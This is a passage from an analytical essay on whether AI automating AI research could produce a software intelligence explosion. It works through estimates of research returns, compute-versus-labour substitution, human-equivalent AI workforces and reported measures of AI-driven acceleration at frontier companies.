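They gave computer vision the most weight because it uses the same kind of neural networks as language models. A preliminary Epoch AI analysis found an r at least as high for language models. They measured effort by the number of authors who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. The bottom row is the weakest estimate. It divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, but few programmers or graduates spend their time inventing better algorithms.

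Eth and Davidson then raised their best guess for r to between 1 and 4. Post-training improvements multiply the gains from better initial training, which might double r. New abilities, such as holding a useful conversation, hardly show up in efficiency figures, and accounting for them might double r again. The evidence for the post-training adjustment is weak, since it relies on an Anthropic estimate that the company called informal and, as Ho notes, did not explain. Applying the adjustment to Ho's tenfold figure would also count the same gains twice, because that figure already includes post-training.

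Another correction instead lowers Eth and Davidson's range to about 0.5 to 2, because past software researchers had rapidly growing compute for experiments, which AI researchers on fixed hardware would lack. Eth and Davidson still thought an accelerating software loop was "at least decently likely", but they weren't confident either way.

Growth differs greatly across that range. Suppose the first doubling takes one month, as Eth and Davidson assume for illustration, and there is no crowding (λ = 1). With r at 0.5, software efficiency grows linearly, reaching 13 times its starting level after a year. With r at 0.7, it rises about 30-fold in a little under a year, even though each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. With r at 2, the equation reaches infinity after 3.4 months. Their estimates are also for training efficiency, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently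 models run. The two improved at nearly the same speed in image recognition, with doubling times of 16 and 15 months, but this may not hold in other fields.

Replacing threefold software growth with tenfold raises estimates of r by a factor of ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, if the growth rate of effort stays the same, because r is a ratio of continuous rates. This is less than the "several-fold" increase Ho expects.

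### What happens when compute counts as an input

Eth and Davidson's correction for fixed hardware can be made explicit. Let research effort E combine labour L and research compute C:

E = C^a L^(1−a)

The exponent a is the weight of compute, so the growth rate of E is a times the growth rate of compute plus (1 − a) times the growth rate of labour. Compute has grown faster than labour, so including it raises the estimated growth of past effort and lowers the estimate of r.

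A further reduction applies if AI multiplies the researchers but not the hardware. Doubling the labour then raises effort by only 2^(1−a), and the ratio that has to exceed 1 for acceleration becomes

r for labour alone = (1 − a) × (growth rate of software) / (growth rate of E)

With staff growing by 60% a year and research compute fourfold, about the pace of OpenAI's total compute, the results are:

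| Weight of compute (a) | Software 2.1-fold a year | Software 3-fold a year | Software 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If compute has no weight, every estimate of software progress implies an explosion. If software grows threefold, a compute weight of 0.31 is enough to prevent one.

The weight can be estimated from companies' spending, because in a competitive market with this kind of equation, each input's share of spending equals its exponent. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, used this rule to compare the contributions of Moore's Law and human researchers. Payroll is about 80% of the value that American research and development organisations produce, so they gave labour a weight of 0.8 and computing 0.2. They measured computing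 by the American stock of computer hardware, in operations per second, and labour by the number of people in computing occupations.

Douglas and Verstyuk wanted to explain why AI papers and patents had doubled only every ten years while computing power doubled every two. Their model gives computing power a weight of 0.2, so doubling it raises output by only 15%, and output takes five such doublings to double. The model explains about 90% of the variation in papers and patents, but only 66% to 79% of the variation in the performance of AI systems. They conclude that Moore's Law is the dominant driver of AI progress but that its effect depends on the people who use the computers.

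The weight of 0.2 is probably too low for frontier AI today, because it comes from research organisations of all kinds, while AI companies spend more than half their money on compute. Douglas and Verstyuk also assumed that AI used a constant share of all computing, but Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Papers and patents are a poor measure of progress if each new one contributes less than the last.

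A weight above 0.5 may be too high, however, because much of that compute goes to answering customers' questions. The rule also assumes a stable share of spending, but Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. A range of 0.2 to 0.6 seems fair, which gives an r for labour alone between 0.4 and 1.3 with software progress at threefold a year.

This correction covers only the compute that researchers use for experiments. Ho argues that existing models also leave out the gains from larger training runs. In an extreme case, where researchers get credit only for the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments that did not depend on scale, software would have improved by about 9% a year, and r would be 0.2 even with compute weighted at zero. This understates researchers' contribution, since someone had to invent the transformer before anyone could scale it up. Ho believes that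 software progress is faster than earlier models assumed, but still came away thinking an explosion less likely than before.

### A current per-researcher constant

Hall's constant divided the whole growth rate by the number of researchers. For a researcher who joins without bringing extra computers, a better figure multiplies the result by labour's weight:

p = (1 − a) × g / N

Here g is the continuous growth rate of software, N is the number of researchers, and λ is 1.

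| Input | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software growth per year | 2.1-fold (g = 0.74) | 3-fold (g = 1.10) | 10-fold (g = 2.30) |
| Researchers (N) | 300,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Labour's weight (1 − a) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Constant (p) | 0.000001 | 0.00007 | 0.0006 |
| One AI's first doubling, without feedback | 700,000 years | 10,500 years | 1,100 years |

The low case attributes the trend to everyone who does AI software research, while the high case attributes it only to a small group at the leading developers. The central case uses a round head count between the two. Hall's figure of 0.00002 falls inside the range, and his conclusion about a single AI with the research ability of one person holds even in the high case.

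The highest value is about 600 times the lowest. The head count accounts for a factor of 100, the software estimate for 3 and labour's weight for 2, so a better count of researchers would narrow the range most. The hardware figure can't be updated in a comparable way without a new head count. Hall based his constant on 30,000 cognitive scientists, but he guessed that about 300,000 people were responsible for progress in hardware and software generally. Dividing the current hardware rate of 0.40 among those 300,000 gives about 0.000001 per person, before any allowance for equipment.

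Some forecasts don't need the head count, N. If AI systems start by doing exactly the work of the existing researchers, N cancels out and progress starts at the measured growth rate, whether there are 3,000 researchers or 300,000. The count matters when a modeller adds a specific number of AI workers, because 30,000 human equivalents would add ten times the smaller workforce but only 10% of the larger one.

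The constant also goes out of date quickly. If staff numbers grow by 60% a year while software keeps improving at the same rate, each researcher's share of the improvement halves about every 18 months. The same halving took roughly ten years in the chip industry.

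## Counting AI work in human equivalents

A per-researcher constant is only useful for AI if the modeller knows how many human researchers an AI workforce is equivalent to. Hall assumed that his first AI does the work of one person. A modeller who starts from a real stock of computer chips can divide its computing power by that of a human brain, or by the computing needed for an hour's worth of research. Modellers can also ignore the chips and measure how much faster research goes when people use AI. These methods can give estimates that differ by orders of magnitude.

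### Dividing by the computing power of a brain

At the pace Solomonoff assumed, his $10 million brain-equivalent machine of 1985 would have cost about $10,000 in 2025. Hall used 10^14 operations a second for a human-equivalent machine, within his earlier range of 10^13 to 10^16. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and that more than 10^21 was unlikely to be needed.

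The world's AI chips are now equivalent to about 15 million Nvidia H100s, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second. The number of human equivalents depends on which estimate of the brain goes into the division:

| Operations per second for one brain | Human equivalents in the world's AI chips |
|---|---|
| 10^13 (Hall's low end) | 1.5 billion |
| 10^14 (Hall's working figure) | 150 million |
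| 10^15 (Carlsmith, probably enough) | 15 million |
| 10^16 (Hall's high end) | 1.5 million |
| 10^21 (Carlsmith, probably more than enough) | 15 |

Hall's working figure implies that the world already has enough hardware for 150 million researchers, but AI plainly doesn't do that much research. The method assumes that software uses its hardware as efficiently as a brain does. It made sense in 1985, when there was no AI researcher to measure, and it can still give a rough idea of when hardware stops being the obstacle. But it is a poor guide to how much work today's systems do, because they may need far more or far less computation than a brain for the same task.

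### Dividing by the computing cost of an hour's work

Language models process text in tokens, which are pieces of words. Each token takes about two operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) that the model uses. Suppose a company sets aside 100,000 chips of the H100 class to run AI researchers. The other inputs here are round numbers chosen for illustration:

1. Each chip achieves 10% of its peak speed, or 10^14 operations a second.
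2. The model uses 100 billion parameters per token, so a token takes 2 × 10^11 operations. Each chip then handles 500 tokens a second, or 1.8 million an hour.
3. The AI needs a million tokens to do what a researcher does in an hour, including reading, reasoning and failed attempts. Each chip therefore does 1.8 researcher-hours of work per hour.
4. The chip runs for 8,760 hours a year and a person works about 2,000, which multiplies the result by 4.4.

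Each chip is worth 7.9 human equivalents, and the company has about 790,000. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Human equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 790,000 |
| 30 billion parameters per token | 2.6 million |
| 1 trillion parameters per token | 79,000 |
| 100,000 tokens per hour of work | 7.9 million |
| 10 million tokens per hour of work | 79,000 |
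| Chips achieve 40% of peak speed | 3.2 million |
| Chips achieve 2% of peak speed | 160,000 |
| AI works only while people are there to supervise | 180,000 |
| All the favourable changes together | 105 million |
| All the unfavourable changes together | 360 |

An engineer inside the company could look up the model size and the chip speed. The number of tokens per hour of work is much harder to estimate, because it varies from task to task and has no upper limit. If the AI can't do a task, no number of tokens will be enough. A modeller who averages only over the tasks the AI completed will therefore count too many human equivalents.

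If a chip rents for $2 an hour, an hour of human-equivalent research costs about $1.10 in the central case, while a researcher who costs $1 million a year costs about $500 an hour. Companies still hire researchers, so AI cannot replace them at that rate in everything they do.

### Copies, speed and quality

The same number of human equivalents can produce different amounts of research, depending on how many copies run and how fast. In the central case, the chips could run 180,000 copies at human speed or 18,000 at ten times human speed (ignoring the extra computing that fast generation usually takes). If the crowding exponent λ is 0.5, the smaller, faster group produces 3.2 times as much research, because fewer researchers get in each other's way. This advantage shrinks if the researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

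Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, makes the same distinction for people who use AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says a tenfold uplift is as if every researcher experienced ten days for each day that passes outside, not as if each became a team of ten. With λ at 0.5, a company would need 100 times as many people to match this uplift.

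Quality is harder to convert than speed. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden convert it into numbers of copies in small steps, asking how many average researchers would speed up progress as much as one modest improvement in everyone's ability. In Davidson's example, one standard deviation of ability speeds up progress as much as tripling the number of researchers, which makes it 1.5 times as fast. He then assumes that every further standard deviation has the same effect.

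In this example, a researcher population good enough to make progress ten times as fast is 5.7 standard deviations above average. The model represents it as 510 times as many average researchers. Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of average researchers could achieve the same thing. He argues that the extra researchers only stand in for better ones, so the model gives the right answer as long as each step in quality helps as much as the previous one.

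That condition is difficult to test, since nobody has data on researchers far better than the best humans. The gains per step might shrink, or they might grow if the most capable mind in the world can see easy discoveries that everyone before it missed. Even the size of the early steps is uncertain. Davidson assumed that ten times the effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) makes research 4 times as fast, but a calculation using a survey of researchers gave him only 2.2. After a thousandfold increase in effective training compute, research would be 64 times as fast using the first figure and about 11 times as fast using the second.

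Some evidence on quality comes from comparing decisions rather than counting output. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic tested whether its model Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is fast improvement at one important part of research, but it doesn't show how many mediocre decisions one good decision is worth.

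### When AI can do only some of the tasks

A single exchange rate also hides the tasks that AI can't do yet. Suppose AI makes 90% of a researcher's work instant and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take ten months still takes one month, so research goes at most ten times as fast, however many copies of the AI are available. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast,

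speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks, but researchers can often change the mix. If writing code no longer takes any effort, they might test fifty versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, the mix is fixed. When σ is between 0 and 1, plentiful work of one kind can partly make up for a shortage of another, but the scarce kind still limits total output.

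With unlimited AI labour on a share α of the tasks, research output can rise at most by a factor of

(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1−σ))

For α = 90%, the limit is 10 if σ is 0. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI uses a central value of 0.61 for σ, which raises the limit to 366. At 0.83, the top of his range, the limit is about 760,000. The familiar tenfold limit holds only if researchers can't change how they work. But the 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy, and it's far from clear that research tasks replace each other as easily as goods and services do.

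### Tadepalli's two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli builds this limit into a complete feedback loop. His model has a fixed number of human researchers, L, and a fixed stock of computers for running AI. Better technology does two things. It makes AI more efficient at tasks it can already do, which is like adding AI workers, and it extends the list of tasks that AI can do at all. X is the total AI labour in human equivalents. As long as people do best by leaving the automated tasks to AI, research output is

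R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Once AI labour is spread so thinly that people would do better by going back to some automated tasks, R is simply L + X. With σ at 0.61 and human researchers alone producing 1, the formula gives:

| Tasks AI can do | 10 AI workers per person | 1,000 AI workers per person | No limit on AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
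| 90% | 11 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | 134,000 |

In the top row, having a hundred times as many AI workers raises output by only about a third, because people still have to do half of the tasks. In the left column, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% doesn't increase output, because there are too few AI workers to do the extra tasks. Many weak AI researchers can therefore produce less than a few better ones, even if they count as more human equivalents in total.

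For growth to become explosive, both kinds of progress have to outrun the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli writes the two conditions as returns ratios, and each has to be above 1:

- efficiency: λη/β
- capability: λμ/((1 − σ)β)

When the technology improves by 1%, AI's efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves quickly, the same computers are spread across more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

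Tadepalli estimates the efficiency ratio at 1.07 by dividing a continuous growth rate of 0.92 in AI efficiency by one of 0.86 in research staff. The staff rate means 2.4 times as many people each year. If staff grew by only 60% a year, the ratio would rise to about 2.

No list shows which research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to measure capability. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person takes. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He then fits a curve to the times people took on the long tasks among METR's 96 test tasks. The curve implies that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work still left to people. Together, these figures give a capability ratio of 3.45.

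Each of those steps is open to question. Plausible values for the curve range from 30% to 73% of the remaining work per doubling. The method also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none longer, but research includes short tasks that require rare judgement and long ones that are routine. METR's test tasks are software and research problems that a machine can be scored on, which may make AI look more capable than it is in a real laboratory.

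Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only span the published evidence. His more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Growth became explosive in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

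The model only partly avoids trading quality for quantity. Within a single task, it treats an AI that does outstanding work as equal to one that does adequate work efficiently. An AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue would count only as more efficient at that task, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It also assumes that people will always do some tasks, and it has no term for the computing power that experiments need.

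### Timing people with and without AI

Measuring the speed-up directly avoids assumptions about tokens and brains. The cleanest design is a randomised trial. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

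In February, METR (2026) reported some evidence of a speed-up in a later trial, but called the data very weak evidence for the size of the change. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part and what they worked on. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure. METR thought it likely that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The original slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current systems. It is still useful mainly for showing that developers misjudged how AI affected their speed.

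That gap is a problem for surveys. In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey about its models, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. In its own larger survey that month, METR asked about speed and value separately. Someone who uses AI to finish ten small jobs in an afternoon may report a huge gain in speed, even if those jobs wouldn't have been worth doing without AI. Value, meaning what the team or its leaders would find useful, is more subjective but closer to what a self-improvement model needs.

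### Shares of work and lines of code

Anthropic estimated, by classifying tasks, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this estimate as a way to show how much of AI research is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled internal work records, messages and documents from July, extracted about 15,000 tasks and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). "Led" means level 4, where AI does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people supervise.

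None of the work reached level 5. More than 90% was at least a collaboration between people and AI. Anthropic weighted the categories by the staff time spent on them. The rise from under 1% in February is much too large to be a classification error, but having Claude rate Claude's work is an obvious weakness.

These shares fit almost any change in research speed:

- If supervising the AI takes as long as doing the work, nothing speeds up.
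- If the 26% takes no staff time and everything else is unchanged, research goes 1.35 times as fast.
- If AI also doubles the speed of the other 64% or so that people share with it, the figure is 2.4.
- If the whole 90% becomes instant, it is 10.

Weighting tasks by staff time is also a problem, because when AI takes over a task completely, people stop spending time on it, and the task loses weight just when AI is contributing most. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects more broadly that the share of work done by AI doesn't capture how AI changes which work a company does.

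Code output has the same weakness. In a June 2026 report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of the year as in the period from 2021 to 2024. Redwood Research had argued that even if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers become much less than 10 times as productive, and probably less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code.

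In July 2026, METR calculated how much the eightfold increase in code would raise research output if each new line were as useful as an old one. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and research output depends equally on coding and on everything else, then 8 times the code gives √8, or 2.8, times the research. Every standard model that METR tried put the gain above 2. Redwood Research disputes the assumption that new lines are as useful as old ones. If only a quarter of the extra code is as valuable as before, the useful amount has risen from 1 to 2.75, and the same formula gives 1.7 times the research.

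### Working back from the pace of progress

A modeller can also start with results and infer how much labour must have produced them. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal benchmark scores, staffing data and about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

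Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the estimate was only about 1.7 before METR added recent unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. A second indicator is Anthropic's public report in August, which also said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version.

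Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the labour. Cotra's estimate goes through three steps:

1. AI capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. If training compute keeps to its old pace, software progress has to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3, since AI may not account for the whole acceleration.
2. Software progress depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress, or 4 to 9 times.
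3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so after several months, sustaining it takes more labour still, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

Informal reports from Anthropic staff put the uplift at about 12, which agrees surprisingly well, although self-reports have misled METR before. Other conversions differ more. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that overall progress would double if researchers worked 5 times as fast, or about 8 times as fast under a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40 times if staff were already 4 times as productive. A doubling of progress could therefore imply an uplift from about 5 to 40.

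For a company with 1,000 researchers, a tenfold increase in labour means AI contributes 9,000 human equivalents if λ is 1. If the researchers work ten times as fast and λ is 0.5, matching them would take 100,000 people, so AI contributes 99,000. Both figures are far below the 790,000 in the earlier example with 100,000 chips. These figures measure what AI added to research, whereas the chip calculation counts all the work AI could do if every task suited it.

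Even these figures may overstate AI's contribution. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power. The paper uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling software progress then takes 3.5 times the labour if research compute stays on its old path, but only twice the labour if research compute is also double what it would have been. In the second case, AI's contribution to the 1,000-person company falls from 2,500 human equivalents to 1,000. Tadepalli concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out more compute for experiments as a cause.

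## Allowing for limited computing power for experiments

Better software lets a developer quickly run more AI researchers on the same chips. Getting more chips takes much longer because, as GovAI notes, hardware improvements usually require years of manufacturing and construction. In a fast software feedback loop, AI labour could therefore multiply while the computing power available for experiments and training runs (research compute) stayed nearly fixed.

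AI researchers need that compute because they can rarely predict from theory whether a new training method will work, so they have to train one model with it and one without, and compare the two. Small trials can be misleading because a method's advantage may depend on scale, as the transformer's did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Josephson (2025) found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10%.

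Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calls limited compute the best objection to an explosion driven by software alone. Before answering it, he gives the sceptics' argument that AI researchers could plan experiments better than people do, but only until the experiments can't be improved further. After that, harder ideas would need more experiments, and with fixed compute, progress would slow down.

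### How well labour can replace compute

The strength of this objection depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and research compute. If researchers become 1% cheaper relative to compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use σ% more researchers per unit of compute. At σ = 0, every experiment needs fixed amounts of labour and compute, so extra researchers add nothing without more compute. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute. The value of 0.61 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* measures how well one research task replaces another, not how well labour replaces compute.

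The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is total research effort, K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight of compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the version used earlier to estimate r with compute as an input.

Choose units so that K, L and F all equal 1 today, then hold K fixed and let L grow. If σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero, leaving

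greatest speed-up = (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ))

With equal weights, γ is 0.5, so the limit is 2^1 = 2 at σ = 0.5 and 2^4 = 16 at σ = 0.8. There is no limit when σ is 1 or above.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 13 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 56 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |
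| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 25,000 | no limit |

The weights matter too. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the limit at σ = 0.8 falls from 16 to 5.

### When the acceleration stops

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software progress becomes explosive with fixed compute. In terms of the crowding exponent λ and the difficulty exponent β, the conditions are:

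- σ above 1: λ > β, the same as without a compute constraint
- σ equal to 1: (1−γ)λ > β
- σ below 1: β < 0, which means that ideas get easier to find as the technology improves

If β were negative, a fixed human workforce would already cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so in their model, a σ below 1 practically rules out an explosion.

A σ of exactly 1 can also prevent an intelligence explosion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that compute has a weight of about two thirds at frontier companies. With that weight and σ = 1, growth in labour alone yields only about a third of the returns to research. This correction lowers their central estimates of r for three fields of AI from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6.

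Even if an explosion is impossible, progress could still accelerate for a while. Each doubling of labour adds less to research effort than the one before, and acceleration stops when a 1% increase in labour raises effort by only 1/r per cent. With equal weights, and with AI labour growing from 1 in step with software efficiency, this happens once the workforce has grown by a factor of

(r − 1)^(σ/(1−σ))

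Here r is the returns ratio when labour and compute grow together. Acceleration begins only if r is above 2. If r is 3, the acceleration ends after a 5-fold increase in labour at σ = 0.7, or a 16-fold increase at σ = 0.8. In the second case, with λ = 1, the growth rate of software peaks at only 1.25 times its starting value.

An earlier Epoch AI post took a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing and concluded that an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson was not sure where this tenfold limit came from, but the formula explains it. With a σ of 0.7, the formula gives less than a tenfold gain for any r below about 3.7.

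If AI instead multiplied a company's labour by a thousand overnight and σ were 0.8, research effort would jump 8.3-fold. Software progress would then slow from that high speed unless r were above 6.6. A compute bottleneck can therefore rule out an explosion and still allow several years of ordinary progress within a single year.

### Two estimates of σ for AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI companies bought as prices changed. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that minimises its costs buys more compute per employee. Taking logarithms gives

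ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/q) + a constant

where w is the wage and q is the price of compute. If a 1% rise in the relative wage comes with 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

They used 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The quality of the data varies:

- **Staff:** headcounts from the data company PitchBook, which don't separate researchers from other employees.
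- **Wages:** financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and otherwise job adverts, salary websites and news reports.
- **Compute prices:** rental prices for the chips that each company was probably using.
- **Training compute:** Epoch AI's estimates for published models.
- **Research compute:** one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

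The baseline model gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies increased their compute per employee by an even larger factor. If the estimate of σ is right, labour can readily replace compute.

The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

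E = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x represents the benefit of learning from smaller runs. If researchers can extrapolate accurately from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier training run, x is 1,000. Better algorithms don't raise E, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training runs by the same proportion.

This model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The cost of near-frontier experiments rose much faster than the cost of staff, yet by this measure the companies hardly replaced experiments with staff. If σ is 0, adding a million AI researchers would achieve nothing without more of these experiments.

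Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Version | Baseline model | Frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Excluding 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as a source of independent price variation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

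They describe the results as qualitatively similar. However, the baseline estimate of 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold, and with equal weights it implies a limit of roughly 300-fold. Its standard error is 0.10, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

The assumption about research compute is a bigger problem. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes unless x does. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fit, so errors in the wage and price data will tend to push σ towards zero. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but any change in it over the decade would distort the results. The 90% figure for OpenAI suggests that experiments used nine times as much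 compute as final training runs, instead of a third as much.

Whitfill and Wu test which model is better by adding training compute to the equation. If the baseline were correct, the estimate of σ should not change, but it changes enormously. This counts against the baseline, though the same errors in wages and prices could produce that result. In 2026 both researchers joined Cunningham and colleagues in calling the findings inconclusive.

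### Smaller experiments and better ones

If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs double, so σ no longer matters and the condition for an explosion goes back to λ > β. Davidson argues that this undermines the original objection, which assumed that one essential input was fixed.

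Sceptics respond with the frontier-experiments model, in which useful experiments have to grow in size with the largest training runs, so the number that can be run stays fixed. Davidson replies that experiments may not have to grow. If AI researchers kept finding ways to learn from smaller runs, x would rise, and so would the number of useful experiments. One improvement in x would not be enough, because the fixed supply of experiments would soon limit progress again. GovAI considers the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but small runs may reveal little about what works at larger and larger scales.

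Davidson also points out that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, leaving enough compute for fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. A commenter on his post replied that the number of experiments each company can run may not have fallen. A company that now spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still put half its training compute into 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the full run. We can't settle this with Whitfill and Wu's data, because they assume a constant ratio of experiment compute to training compute.

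AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the software. Some improvements, such as better tools built around an existing model, need few large experiments. Davidson argues that an explosion needs only one workable route, whereas the production function treats research as limited by its scarcest input. However, the easiest route might stop producing improvements long before software had improved a hundredfold.

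### Extrapolating from factories to millions of AI researchers

Before Whitfill and Wu's paper, the debate relied on estimates of σ from the wider economy. Davidson gives a range equivalent to about 0.45 to 0.87, which means that unlimited labour could speed up research between 2 and 100 times. He doubts that these numbers apply to AI research:

- Studies typically observe changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital. An explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude.
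- They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every employee to the level of the company's best would make progress six times as fast.
- Estimates over longer periods give a higher σ, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks.

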